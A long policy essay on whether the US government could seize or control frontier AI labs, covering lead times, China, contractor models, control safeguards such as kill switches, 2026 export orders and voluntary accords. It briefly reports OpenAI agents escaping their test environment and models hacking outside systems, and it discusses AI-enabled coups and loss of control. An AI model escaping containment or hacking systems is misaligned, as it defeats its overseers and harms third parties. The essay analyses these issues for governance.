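A seized lab could keep every employee and still lose its lead if its research stalled. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found that the best model whose weights anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026.

Suppose the government seized the leading lab on 1 January 2027, and nobody improved its model while officials sorted out who was in charge. If open-weight developers kept up their pace, anyone could download an equally good model by about 1 April. By 1 July, open-weight models would be roughly three months ahead of the government's. If the lab also had an unreleased model two months better than its public one, the government's lead would last until about 1 June.

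Open-weight developers might not keep up this pace, because they learn partly from the leading labs, sometimes by training on the answers their models give, and a halt there could slow them too. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Early in 2026 jhallard put the American labs' lead over their Chinese competitors at about seven months, which would move the date in the example from April to August. Even so, a seized AI project would lose its lead quickly, unlike the steel mills that Truman seized, which could still make the same steel when their owners got them back eight weeks later.

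An older model is still useful for some work. Armed forces often care more about reliability than about having the newest system, and a model that sorts paperwork keeps working when a competitor releases a better one. In cyberwarfare, however, a small advantage over an opponent can matter a great deal.

### China steers its labs

According to The Cairo Review, Beijing has much more leverage over private companies than Washington does. It can subject them to cybersecurity reviews, make them register their models, decide who gets computing power and give instructions through Communist Party channels. Yet it mostly steers labs that remain in private hands, for instance by having state-owned companies build computing centres and by setting technical standards. This suggests that American law is not the only thing preventing a takeover in the United States.

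The Cairo Review's explanation is that China could lose talent and speed in a takeover. A nationalised lab that lost its best researchers, or answered mainly to bureaucrats, could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. The evidence is indirect. Chinese policy documents emphasise attracting talent, reforming pay and letting researchers move between companies and institutes, which suggests that officials worry about driving people away but does not prove that this worry is what stops them from taking over labs.

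Beijing may also have little to gain from owning the labs, because it can already get most of what it wants by giving them instructions, as The Cairo Review points out. A government that can overrule a lab whenever it likes is close to having the final say, even if it rarely steps in. China therefore shows fairly clearly that a state with the legal power to seize a lab won't necessarily do so, but it is weaker evidence that a seizure would fail.

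Beijing might go further if one lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, if there were a major safety or political incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, The Cairo Review expects Beijing to start with tighter licensing and compulsory government access, and to reserve formal expropriation for a company it could not manage any other way.

### Stopping a lab, or hiring someone to run it

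A government that only wanted to stop a project would need much less skill than one that wanted to lead the field. It would have to guard the model's weights, shut down the computers and find someone able to judge whether work could safely resume.

In June 2026 the administration showed that it needed very little expertise to stop releases. It restricted Anthropic's newest models, and according to Transformer, CAISI's tests of them seem to have had little influence on the decision. It also pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result "an almost complete moratorium on new releases" (quoted in PYMNTS, *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies*, 2026). He also complained that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed.

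Stopping work inside a lab would take more knowledge than stopping a release. A data centre may train a new model in one hall and run existing models for customers in the next, and officials who could not tell the two apart would have to shut down both. If they stopped only one lab, its competitors would continue.

A government that wanted the work to continue could pay a contractor to manage it. The United States does this with its nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The government owns them, and the Energy Department's nuclear agency decides what they should do, but contractors run them. The scientists work for the contractor and are not on the federal pay scale. When the government replaces a contractor, most of the scientists keep their jobs. The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 until 2006, when a new company took over, and another company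 replaced that one in 2018.

A seized AI lab could work much the same way, perhaps with its existing managers under contract. This would avoid the federal salary cap and spare officials from making technical decisions every day. They would still need enough experts to tell whether the contractor was doing a good job, and CAISI is very small for that. The comparison is weaker on speed and competition. A warhead design can stay in service for decades, and an American weapons designer has no rival company to join. A frontier lab has to produce something better every few months, with staff its competitors are eager to hire.

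Automation may eventually reduce the government's dependence on those staff. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code. jhallard contrasts a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives oversee largely automated research. The second would be much easier for the government to control, because it can replace executives and has decades of experience managing defence contractors. More of the automated lab's know-how would also be in software and weights, which officials could seize.

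Nobody knows how far a lab's dependence on its researchers will fall. jhallard concedes that the last 50 people in the building might remain indispensable, but thinks the most likely outcome in the long run may be "nationalization by patience", in which the government waits until a lab can survive a takeover. Waiting makes sense for a government that wants AI for its armed forces, but much less for one that believes the founders' warnings, because a lab that barely needs its researchers would be close to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei wants the law to prevent.

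## Whether state control would make the project safer

Even if a government found a contractor to run a seized lab, it might decide against the seizure because the same model could be just as dangerous under state control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI far more capable than people will do what they want, and buying the company would not give officials a way to do so. A takeover would reduce the danger only if the government acted differently from the previous owners.

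### Four kinds of danger

The founders' most serious warnings are about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended and people cannot stop it. A takeover would help if officials slowed the work down, but it would do harm if they rushed it or drove away the people who understood the risks.

Another danger is misuse by outsiders, such as terrorists who use a model to design a biological weapon. The state could keep the model off the market and guard its weights, though a famous government project might attract more determined thieves.

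The people who control the system could misuse it too. A chief executive or president with exclusive use of very powerful AI might no longer have to worry about courts, elections or competitors. A government takeover would move that power from the chief executive to officials who already command an army.

Countries may also race each other, cutting corners on safety or even going to war to stop a rival from winning. A state project might give one country enough of a lead to slow down, or it might frighten its rivals into speeding up.

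In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate several possible futures on much the same dangers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default if companies build it soon. They use "lock-in" to mean a lasting bad outcome, such as a permanent dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
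|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lead, with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they depend heavily on the kind of national project being considered. The paper assumes a race to build superintelligence and gain a decisive military advantage, so the project's poor score on war is unsurprising.

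*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) rates state control more favorably. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, ranks a national project as better than private companies on safety, security and legitimacy, but worse on peacefulness and the risk that its owner will misuse it. In both analyses, a takeover would make AI harder for outsiders to misuse but raise the risks of conflict and abuse of power. They differ on loss of control, the main danger the founders warn about.

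### The case for one public project

Companies have strong reasons to release models quickly. Belfield points to competitors, shareholders and limited cash, and adds that a company does not bear all the harm from a disaster it causes. Schneier and Sanders think public labs could avoid competing training runs meant to impress investors, and could decide how much computing to use by weighing the costs and benefits to the public. They would also have the labs aim for useful AI instead of AGI, which would remove much of the danger if officials kept to it.

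A single project could also stop without losing ground to a domestic competitor. The labs have published policies that commit them to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, but Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doubts that they would keep these commitments under competition. Anthropic's policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. A government with the only project could set one threshold for pausing that applied to everyone.

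Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that even a short pause might be worth a lot if it came when AI systems could do research themselves. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Suppose a lab had AI systems that could do the work of 10,000 safety researchers. A three-month pause would then give it 2,500 researcher-years of safety work before it built anything more powerful, provided the systems were trustworthy enough to use.

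On security, Belfield cites a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. Level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level five is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. In 2024 no AI company had reached level three. A lab would struggle to go much further alone, partly because American employers generally cannot reject applicants for being non-citizens unless the government requires it.

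But Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that the government could require strong security at several private labs and help pay for it. Merging the labs would leave fewer systems to secure but make the remaining target much more valuable. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing models than to stop China, which has the skill to attempt a difficult theft and would have a stronger motive.

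Public accountability may be the best reason for a takeover if AI becomes extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI quickly led to superintelligence. Whoever controlled the project might be able to disarm other countries and in effect govern the world. Democratic governments have some experience restraining powerful leaders, but company boards were never designed to restrain that kind of power, and a chief executive who had it might ignore them.

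The same analysis contains a good argument against state control. A company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the government above it has far more force and can watch it and step in. Nobody in the same country could do that to the government's own project.

### The safeguards it would need

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development, but asks how to make a centralised project less dangerous. The proposal's main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts, which Congress would give binding authority over the project. Before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it wider access, its staff would have to present a safety case, a structured and evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe enough. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority.

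Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The person who carries out requests to stop or pause training would have no contact with the model, in case it had learnt to manipulate people. Auditors would check whether the project followed its own rules, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Staff could also challenge decisions anonymously through a representative.

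This approach comes partly from nuclear regulation, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a convincing safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible by the time the project can train one, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that had started the project to beat China would then be strongly tempted to weaken the rules.

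Belfield proposes running the project as a partnership between the US government, its allies and the companies, a little like the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The US government would make the final decisions, but it would have to explain them to partners who could object or leave. Belfield also wants oversight by Congress and the courts, and strong protection for whistleblowers. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns, though delays might matter less to a government that wanted slower AI than to an air force.

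Forethought's international plan would put tighter limits on what any one government could do. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but a major decision, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among those countries, and each country's leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

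In a 2024 analysis, Forethought asked what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become hugely powerful. Divided weights and kill switches are at least a partial answer, because they give other governments a physical means of stopping the project. A board created by Congress could rely only on the law, which Congress or a determined president might change or defy.

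### The case against

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. When several labs compete, each has experts with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing at the others. Competition also pushes labs to sell their best systems, so other people can use them. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself, and might more easily train them to be secretly loyal to one person.

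Someone attempting a coup usually needs soldiers and officials willing to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* imagines a leader who relies instead on exclusive access to millions of superintelligent AI systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that even a perfectly aligned system would be catastrophic if it loyally served the person staging the coup. A project could therefore solve the problem its founders warn about while increasing the risk of a coup.

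How much weight to give this depends on how likely loss of control seems. Suppose a takeover would halve that risk but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who put the risk of losing control at 25%, the top of Amodei's range, would gain 12.5 points of safety for five and should favour the takeover. At 10%, the bottom of the range, the two effects cancel out. The authors of Forethought's 2024 analysis put the risk below 10%, which helps explain their conclusion. (The halving and the five points are invented, and nobody has good estimates of either.)

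Secrecy could make the project's mistakes harder to catch. Belfield notes that officials hid the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and even the vice president. During the Cold War, secrecy helped sustain American panics about a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A secret AI project could overestimate China's progress in the same way and take risks to stay ahead of a competitor that was actually behind.

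The armed forces would probably also want to use what the project built. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was trying to remove Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and after a takeover there would be no company left to refuse. A military project would look threatening from abroad. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for claiming both that AI needs strong safety rules and that America must keep a decisive lead. The Chinese government can conclude from this that the American labs are already part of a national-security project, and a takeover would confirm it.

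Belfield says a rival that expected to lose the race would have three choices: accept American dominance, negotiate, or try to stop the project by coercion, from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes. The rival might also work faster. Suppose American labs were six months ahead, and merging them gained four months. If the merger prompted China to make changes that gained it five months, the American lead would shrink to five months, leaving less time for a pause than before the merger.

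Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, objects to state control of any kind, including minority shareholdings. Thierer sees competition as a way of discovering which ideas work, and expects that officials choosing between technical approaches would protect established ones. The point applies to safety research too. If one management ran every American lab and backed a flawed method of controlling AI, nobody else would be working at the frontier with a different one.

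Much of Thierer's argument is about lost innovation, which won't worry an official who believes the founders and wants AI to advance more slowly. His argument about political interference is harder to dismiss. Thierer reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. Officials who would do that for a steel plant might also keep a risky AI model running because it was popular or the armed forces had come to rely on it.

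### Seizing one lab out of four

Suppose a lab's founders tell the government that their next model may escape human control. Three other labs are three, four and six months behind. The government believes the founders, seizes their lab and stops the work.

If the other labs continue at the same pace, the first of them reaches the dangerous point around 1 April, the next around 1 May and the last around 1 July. The government has therefore delayed the danger by three months. It has also stopped the one lab whose founders were worried enough to say so, and the other labs may now keep their worries to themselves.

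Suppose each of the four labs had a 10% chance of losing control of such a model. If these chances were independent, the chance that at least one lab would lose control would be about 34%. Stopping one lab would lower that to about 27%. But the labs use similar methods, so the chances are probably not independent. If the flaw were in a shared method, stopping one lab might do little more than delay the loss of control.

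Three months would still be useful if officials used them to examine the model and found clear evidence of danger. They could show the evidence to the other labs, and perhaps to Congress. But unless the government could make the other labs stop, it would be relying on their goodwill just when each had a chance to take the lead.

### Seizing all of them

To stop every American lab, the government would have to repeat the legal and financial effort for each one. It would also have to prevent anyone from starting a new lab with the staff who left. The more serious proposals therefore combine a central project with a ban on frontier training elsewhere.

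Under Forethought's draft treaty, member countries would allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval. Better methods let developers achieve the same results with less computing, so officials would have to keep revising the limit. For this reason, Barnett and Scher think the amount of computing is probably an inadequate measure of danger.

Belfield would use the supply of chips to bring the remaining labs into the joint project. The project would get the newest chips first, or exclusively, and private labs would get them a generation later. This avoids an outright ban but takes years, because each new stage of the project would come one to two years after the last. That would be too late to restrain a lab three months behind, which already has the chips it needs.

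A president in a hurry might try to use the Defense Production Act to take control of the computing power the project needs. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that, if the courts allowed it, this could in practice ban frontier training outside the project. The quickest way might be to start with the few cloud companies whose data centres the labs rent. These companies already have some influence over what the labs release. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud business reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5 that led the government to restrict the model.

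If one of the three labs were Chinese, none of this would apply to it, and the United States would have to persuade Beijing to stop too, or threaten it. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if those governments agree to. They concede that a national project could make a halt easier to arrange at home because there would be fewer developers to coordinate. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a separate team, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's laboratories, develop ways to check that other countries are keeping such an agreement.

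### What the disagreement turns on

Supporters and opponents of a takeover often make different assumptions about how the government would behave. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee public AI labs more rigorously than venture capitalists have. Thierer points to the current chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. A president will usually trust his own administration, so Thierer's objection may not stop him from wanting a takeover. But it should worry members of Congress from the other party, whose votes he would probably need, and even his allies would have to consider who might control the lab after the next election.

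They also disagree about how much time a project would have. With a two-year lead over China, a government could merge the labs, pause for a year and still be ahead. With a lead of about three months, which is Raschka's estimate for the best open-weight model, a year's pause would probably lose the lead unless China paused too. Supporters hope that pooling the labs' computers would lengthen the lead, but Forethought expected in a 2024 analysis that China would respond by speeding up.

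The largest disagreement is over whether officials would slow the project or speed it up. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an American company builds AI that can do AI research, and its competitors, some of them Chinese, are only months behind. The US government merges all American AI development into one project because it fears being overtaken. The facts are nearly the same as in the case of the four labs, but this government takes over to win. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high whether companies or the US government lead the race, and as low only if everyone stops.

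## Whether milder controls make a takeover unnecessary

A government that fears the labs, but doubts it could run one any better, can try milder controls first. In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that these would usually be enough. They expected the United States to gain control over frontier AI gradually, combining partial measures as its security needs grew, and to take over a whole company only as a last resort. They called this process soft nationalisation.

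### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke start from the fact that private American companies lead the field, so one of them will probably own the first AI able to shift the balance of power. The US government has treated military and technological superiority as essential for decades, and will want a say over such a system. But it wants fairly specific things, such as access for its own agencies, a way to keep the system from China, and limits on the most dangerous uses, and it can get each without owning the company. Owning one would also be expensive and awkward, because the biggest companies have built AI into the rest of their business, and American politicians mostly believe that competition produces better technology than state management does.

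One list of measures a government could choose from has 13 groups. They cover oversight and management of a lab; limits on its research, customers, products and computing; rules for its staff and security; and shares in its ownership or profits. The measures within a group can range from ordinary regulation to nearly complete control.

The events of 2026 fit much of this. Officials intervened over hacking, which is a security problem, and asked for access and delay rather than ownership. The gradual build-up is harder to see. In June the administration took ten days to go from voluntary testing to forcing a model off the market, and by the end of September it was asking the companies to police themselves.

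The thesis is also hard to refute, since almost any intervention short of a purchase counts as support for it. It is mainly a claim about ownership, and enough partial measures could still give the government control of a project it doesn't own, so it matters what each measure lets officials decide.

### Thirty days' notice

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. According to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's main tasks for federal agencies were to use advanced AI in cyber defence sooner, set up a voluntary framework for working with the developers of "covered frontier models", and prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled cybercrime.

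The NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the test. The developer of a covered model would then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government pick together. Some of the press mistook this for a month's review before public release. Trump set no limit on how long the trusted partners could have a model to themselves.

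If the labs cooperated, the government would get an early look at the strongest models and some influence over who received them first, but no power to stop anything. Trump invoked no statute and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security expects the courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme that no law authorized. A lab could therefore decline to take part, or release its model once the thirty days had passed, whatever the testers had found.

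The testers might not have found much by then. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for the tests, had lost a third of its staff.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful about the order. A compulsory system would need a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and the order at least directs agencies to build one.

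### The export order

The administration used compulsion ten days later. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including the company's own employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

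Officials did not explain their concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that someone had shown them a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which consisted mainly of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The company said the capability demonstrated was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that holding every lab to the same standard would essentially stop new releases.

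The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the most likely authority as the export control law of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. It could reach people inside the United States because export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner there as an export. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the ordinary rules of judicial review, so this order would probably have been harder for Anthropic to fight than the Pentagon's.

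On 27 June, Anthropic announced that the government would let it restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its safeguards, let officials evaluate models before release, share what it learnt about jailbreaks and misuse, and put resources into joint safety research. The administration had used a compulsory power to get the sort of cooperation that Trump had made voluntary in early June.

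An export rule governs who may receive a technology, so the Commerce Department could not use it to make Anthropic hand over the weights, delete a model or stop training the next one. American staff could in principle have kept working with both models throughout.

### From a request to an accord

OpenAI came next, and this time the government apparently needed only to ask. On 26 June the company gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it broadly as planned. It said it did this at the government's request and had told officials who the partners were. Altman announced the change on social media with the words "Bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank.

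Officials thus got a 12-day delay and knew who had the model, without publicly citing any legal power. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but the government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market, and the Center for American Progress is surely right that this made the request harder to turn down.

In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June, but declined to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Stopping such sharing could directly affect safety, because the British institute has found vulnerabilities in American models before release. Outsiders cannot tell what the government gained without seeing the text.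 The June order gives the framework no statutory force, so officials would need another law, such as the export rules, to punish a company that ignored it.

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". News reports describe no new powers over the labs. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia also signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI.

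The accord has four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and tries to ensure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
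- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they already followed several of these practices.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties and gives officials no power to inspect a lab or stop a model. The auditors report to the board. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a 10-person board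 to police AI tools but did not name any members.

### What a federal shareholding would control

Trump has also shown interest in the public owning part of the leading labs. The Cairo Review describes this as an apparent proposal from early June 2026, with Intel as the precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already promised the company. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

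Ordinary shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and a few other large decisions. They can sometimes inspect company records or sue directors who breach their duties. They have no right to see model weights, choose customers or cancel a training run. At Anthropic, a minority shareholder would have even less power, because the founders' single share can outvote all the others on most matters.

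A government stake could come with stronger rights, as the golden share in U.S. Steel did. A golden share that let the government veto the training and release of a lab's models would come close to a takeover, however little of the company the government owned.

Ownership also gives the state a reason to want the company to grow. A 10% stake in Anthropic would be worth $150 billion at the company's offer price. If officials ordered a long pause and the shares fell by a fifth, the government would lose $30 billion on paper. A president who had presented the stake as a good investment might hesitate to order the pause. For a government worried about catastrophe, a plain shareholding might therefore be worse than owning no shares.

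### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics from both left and right argue that these measures amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress contends that Trump has "assumed control" over frontier releases by deciding what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. *What Should Be Done* (26 June 2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. The paper's author had argued when Trump signed the June order that the voluntary programme would in practice be compulsory preapproval, and thought the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved this right.

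"Licensing system" is perhaps too orderly a name for the June arrangement. A company that applies for a licence normally knows what the test is, how long the answer will take and where it can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release and without any evident rule. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions.

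Secret terms make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who, before an election, approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. A president could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. In its article on the chokepoint state, Just Security adds that big labs may not mind such an arrangement, since it gives companies with access to the White House an advantage over smaller ones.

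Some people suspected that the order against Anthropic was really about its quarrel with the Pentagon. Allies of the administration deny this, but the secrecy makes it impossible to rule out. The later request to OpenAI is some evidence against the suspicion, because OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms and still had to limit its release.

The best defence of the administration is that it had to act before any proper system existed. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, and the agencies still had seven weeks to finish the classified test. If officials believed that foreign hackers could get round the model's safeguards, they could hardly wait until August, let alone for Congress to act. A public explanation might also have shown attackers how to do it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that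 another administration might have acted similarly. Flexibility also helped the companies, as both restrictions ended within three weeks.

This justifies the order of 12 June better than it justifies what followed. By October the emergency had been over for more than three months, and the government could have published its general rules without describing any particular jailbreak. Just Security observed in its legal analysis that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no choice but to send private, one-off orders. That is a good excuse for the department but a poor one for the White House, which opposes broader rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

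Several of the critics want a milder control, set out in law, instead of a takeover. The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to override the decision. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. Anthropic repeated its call for a statutory blocking power on the day it lost its two models.

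### Steps towards a takeover

The Cairo Review expects the United States to tighten its control over the labs in three stages. The first is visibility, in which companies must report on their models, computing clusters and incidents. The second is conditional permission, in which officials get access to training runs, decide whether companies can release some models and to whom, and have a say over the most dangerous abilities. The third is operational integration, in which labs run classified projects, depend on military contracts and use secure facilities, and the government directs some of their capacity. Outright nationalisation becomes a serious option only if the government is disappointed with these stages or a crisis occurs.

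The United States has not taken the stages in order. Military users got access to Claude in 2024 and Anthropic has engineers inside the NSA, both of which belong to the third stage. In June officials decided who could have access to two companies' models, a second-stage measure. The first stage is still incomplete, because President Biden's reporting rule for training runs is no longer in force and federal testing remains voluntary, at least formally.

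The Cairo Review also names four events that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond it:

- **A dangerous threshold.** A model shows a widely recognised leap in hacking, biology, independent research or strategic planning, especially if its own maker thinks general release unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn too late about a major training run, a jump in ability or a deployment, or cannot evaluate it themselves.
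- **Military dependence.** The armed forces come to rely on frontier models and demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the company.
- **A foreign shock.** China makes a breakthrough, or a rival joins frontier models to its military systems in a way that threatens the American lead.

Mythos was an early case of the first, and it led to three weeks of export controls. The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic looks like an early case of the third, and it ended in a boycott. Such events evidently have to be quite severe to lead to a takeover. Politicians also show signs of considering one. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and describes it as contingency planning.

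Partial controls can make a takeover less likely, since an official who can already delay a dangerous release has less reason to take over the company. But these controls can also make a takeover easier, because they train inspectors, accustom companies to taking orders and give lawyers precedents to cite. The Cairo Review argued after the Fable 5 dispute that such episodes usually create pressure for new authority, because they reveal that nobody has settled who decides. Events over the next few months only partly supported this. The administration wrote a framework but kept it secret, then turned to an accord that it cannot enforce.

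Controls on American releases have a drawback that may keep them from expanding much further. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June measures could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. A foreign customer that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to prefer a model whose weights it can download and keep.

If a president became convinced that a lab was about to lose control of a superintelligent system, the government would probably not work through the stages one at a time. Cheng and Katzke's argument is strongest when a government's worry grows slowly enough for it to try one measure, see whether it works and then try another.

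### What happens before release

The controls of 2026 mostly apply when a lab releases a model. This makes sense if the danger is criminal use, but much less sense if the danger is loss of control, because a lab could lose control of a model it has not released.

A 30-day review before release would probably have come too late when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer. Recursive self-improvement would not require a release either. A lab could use each model to build the next and release nothing until the end, or release only an older model that officials had already cleared.

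The order of 12 June did affect work inside the lab in one respect, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models. Such an order could badly disrupt research at a company with many foreign researchers. But it would exclude people by nationality and leave everyone else free to continue the most dangerous work.

The September accord explicitly covers training, but it relies on the company's own monitoring, an auditor the company hires and the company's own board. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day the companies signed it that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee might have handled those warnings better, but if it had not, no official would have had a right to know.

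Whether controls on release are an adequate substitute for a takeover therefore depends on where an official thinks the danger lies. Suppose that release controls remove all the danger from released models, that a takeover would also halve the danger inside the lab, and that the takeover would do harm worth 3 points on the same scale. One official sees 8 points of danger from released models and 2 from inside the lab. With release controls in place, a takeover would remove only 1 more point, so it is not worth the harm. Another official sees 2 points from released models and 8 from inside. For this official a takeover would remove 4 more points, which is enough to justify it. (The numbers are invented, and a takeover could easily make things worse inside the lab.)

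The second official should first ask whether a milder control could also cover what happens inside the lab. Amodei's November plan includes two such controls, evaluators inside each lab and a waiting period between models. Officials would need the evaluators to enforce the waiting period, because someone inside the lab would have to see whether the researchers were waiting. LawAI has called for mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into how labs use their models internally. None of these measures was compulsory at the federal level in early December 2026.

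## Whether the industry steers the officials who would have to act

Officials may have left reporting on internal models voluntary because they thought a law would be unwise, or because the companies talked them out of one. A lab would fight a takeover much harder than a reporting rule, so a government that gives in to the companies on reporting is unlikely to take over a lab.

### How a small industry can outweigh the public

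The classic account of regulatory capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. He rejected the idea that governments regulate only to protect the public when markets fail, and argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry wants things only the state can provide, such as subsidies or barriers against new competitors, and politicians want votes and campaign money, which the industry can help supply.

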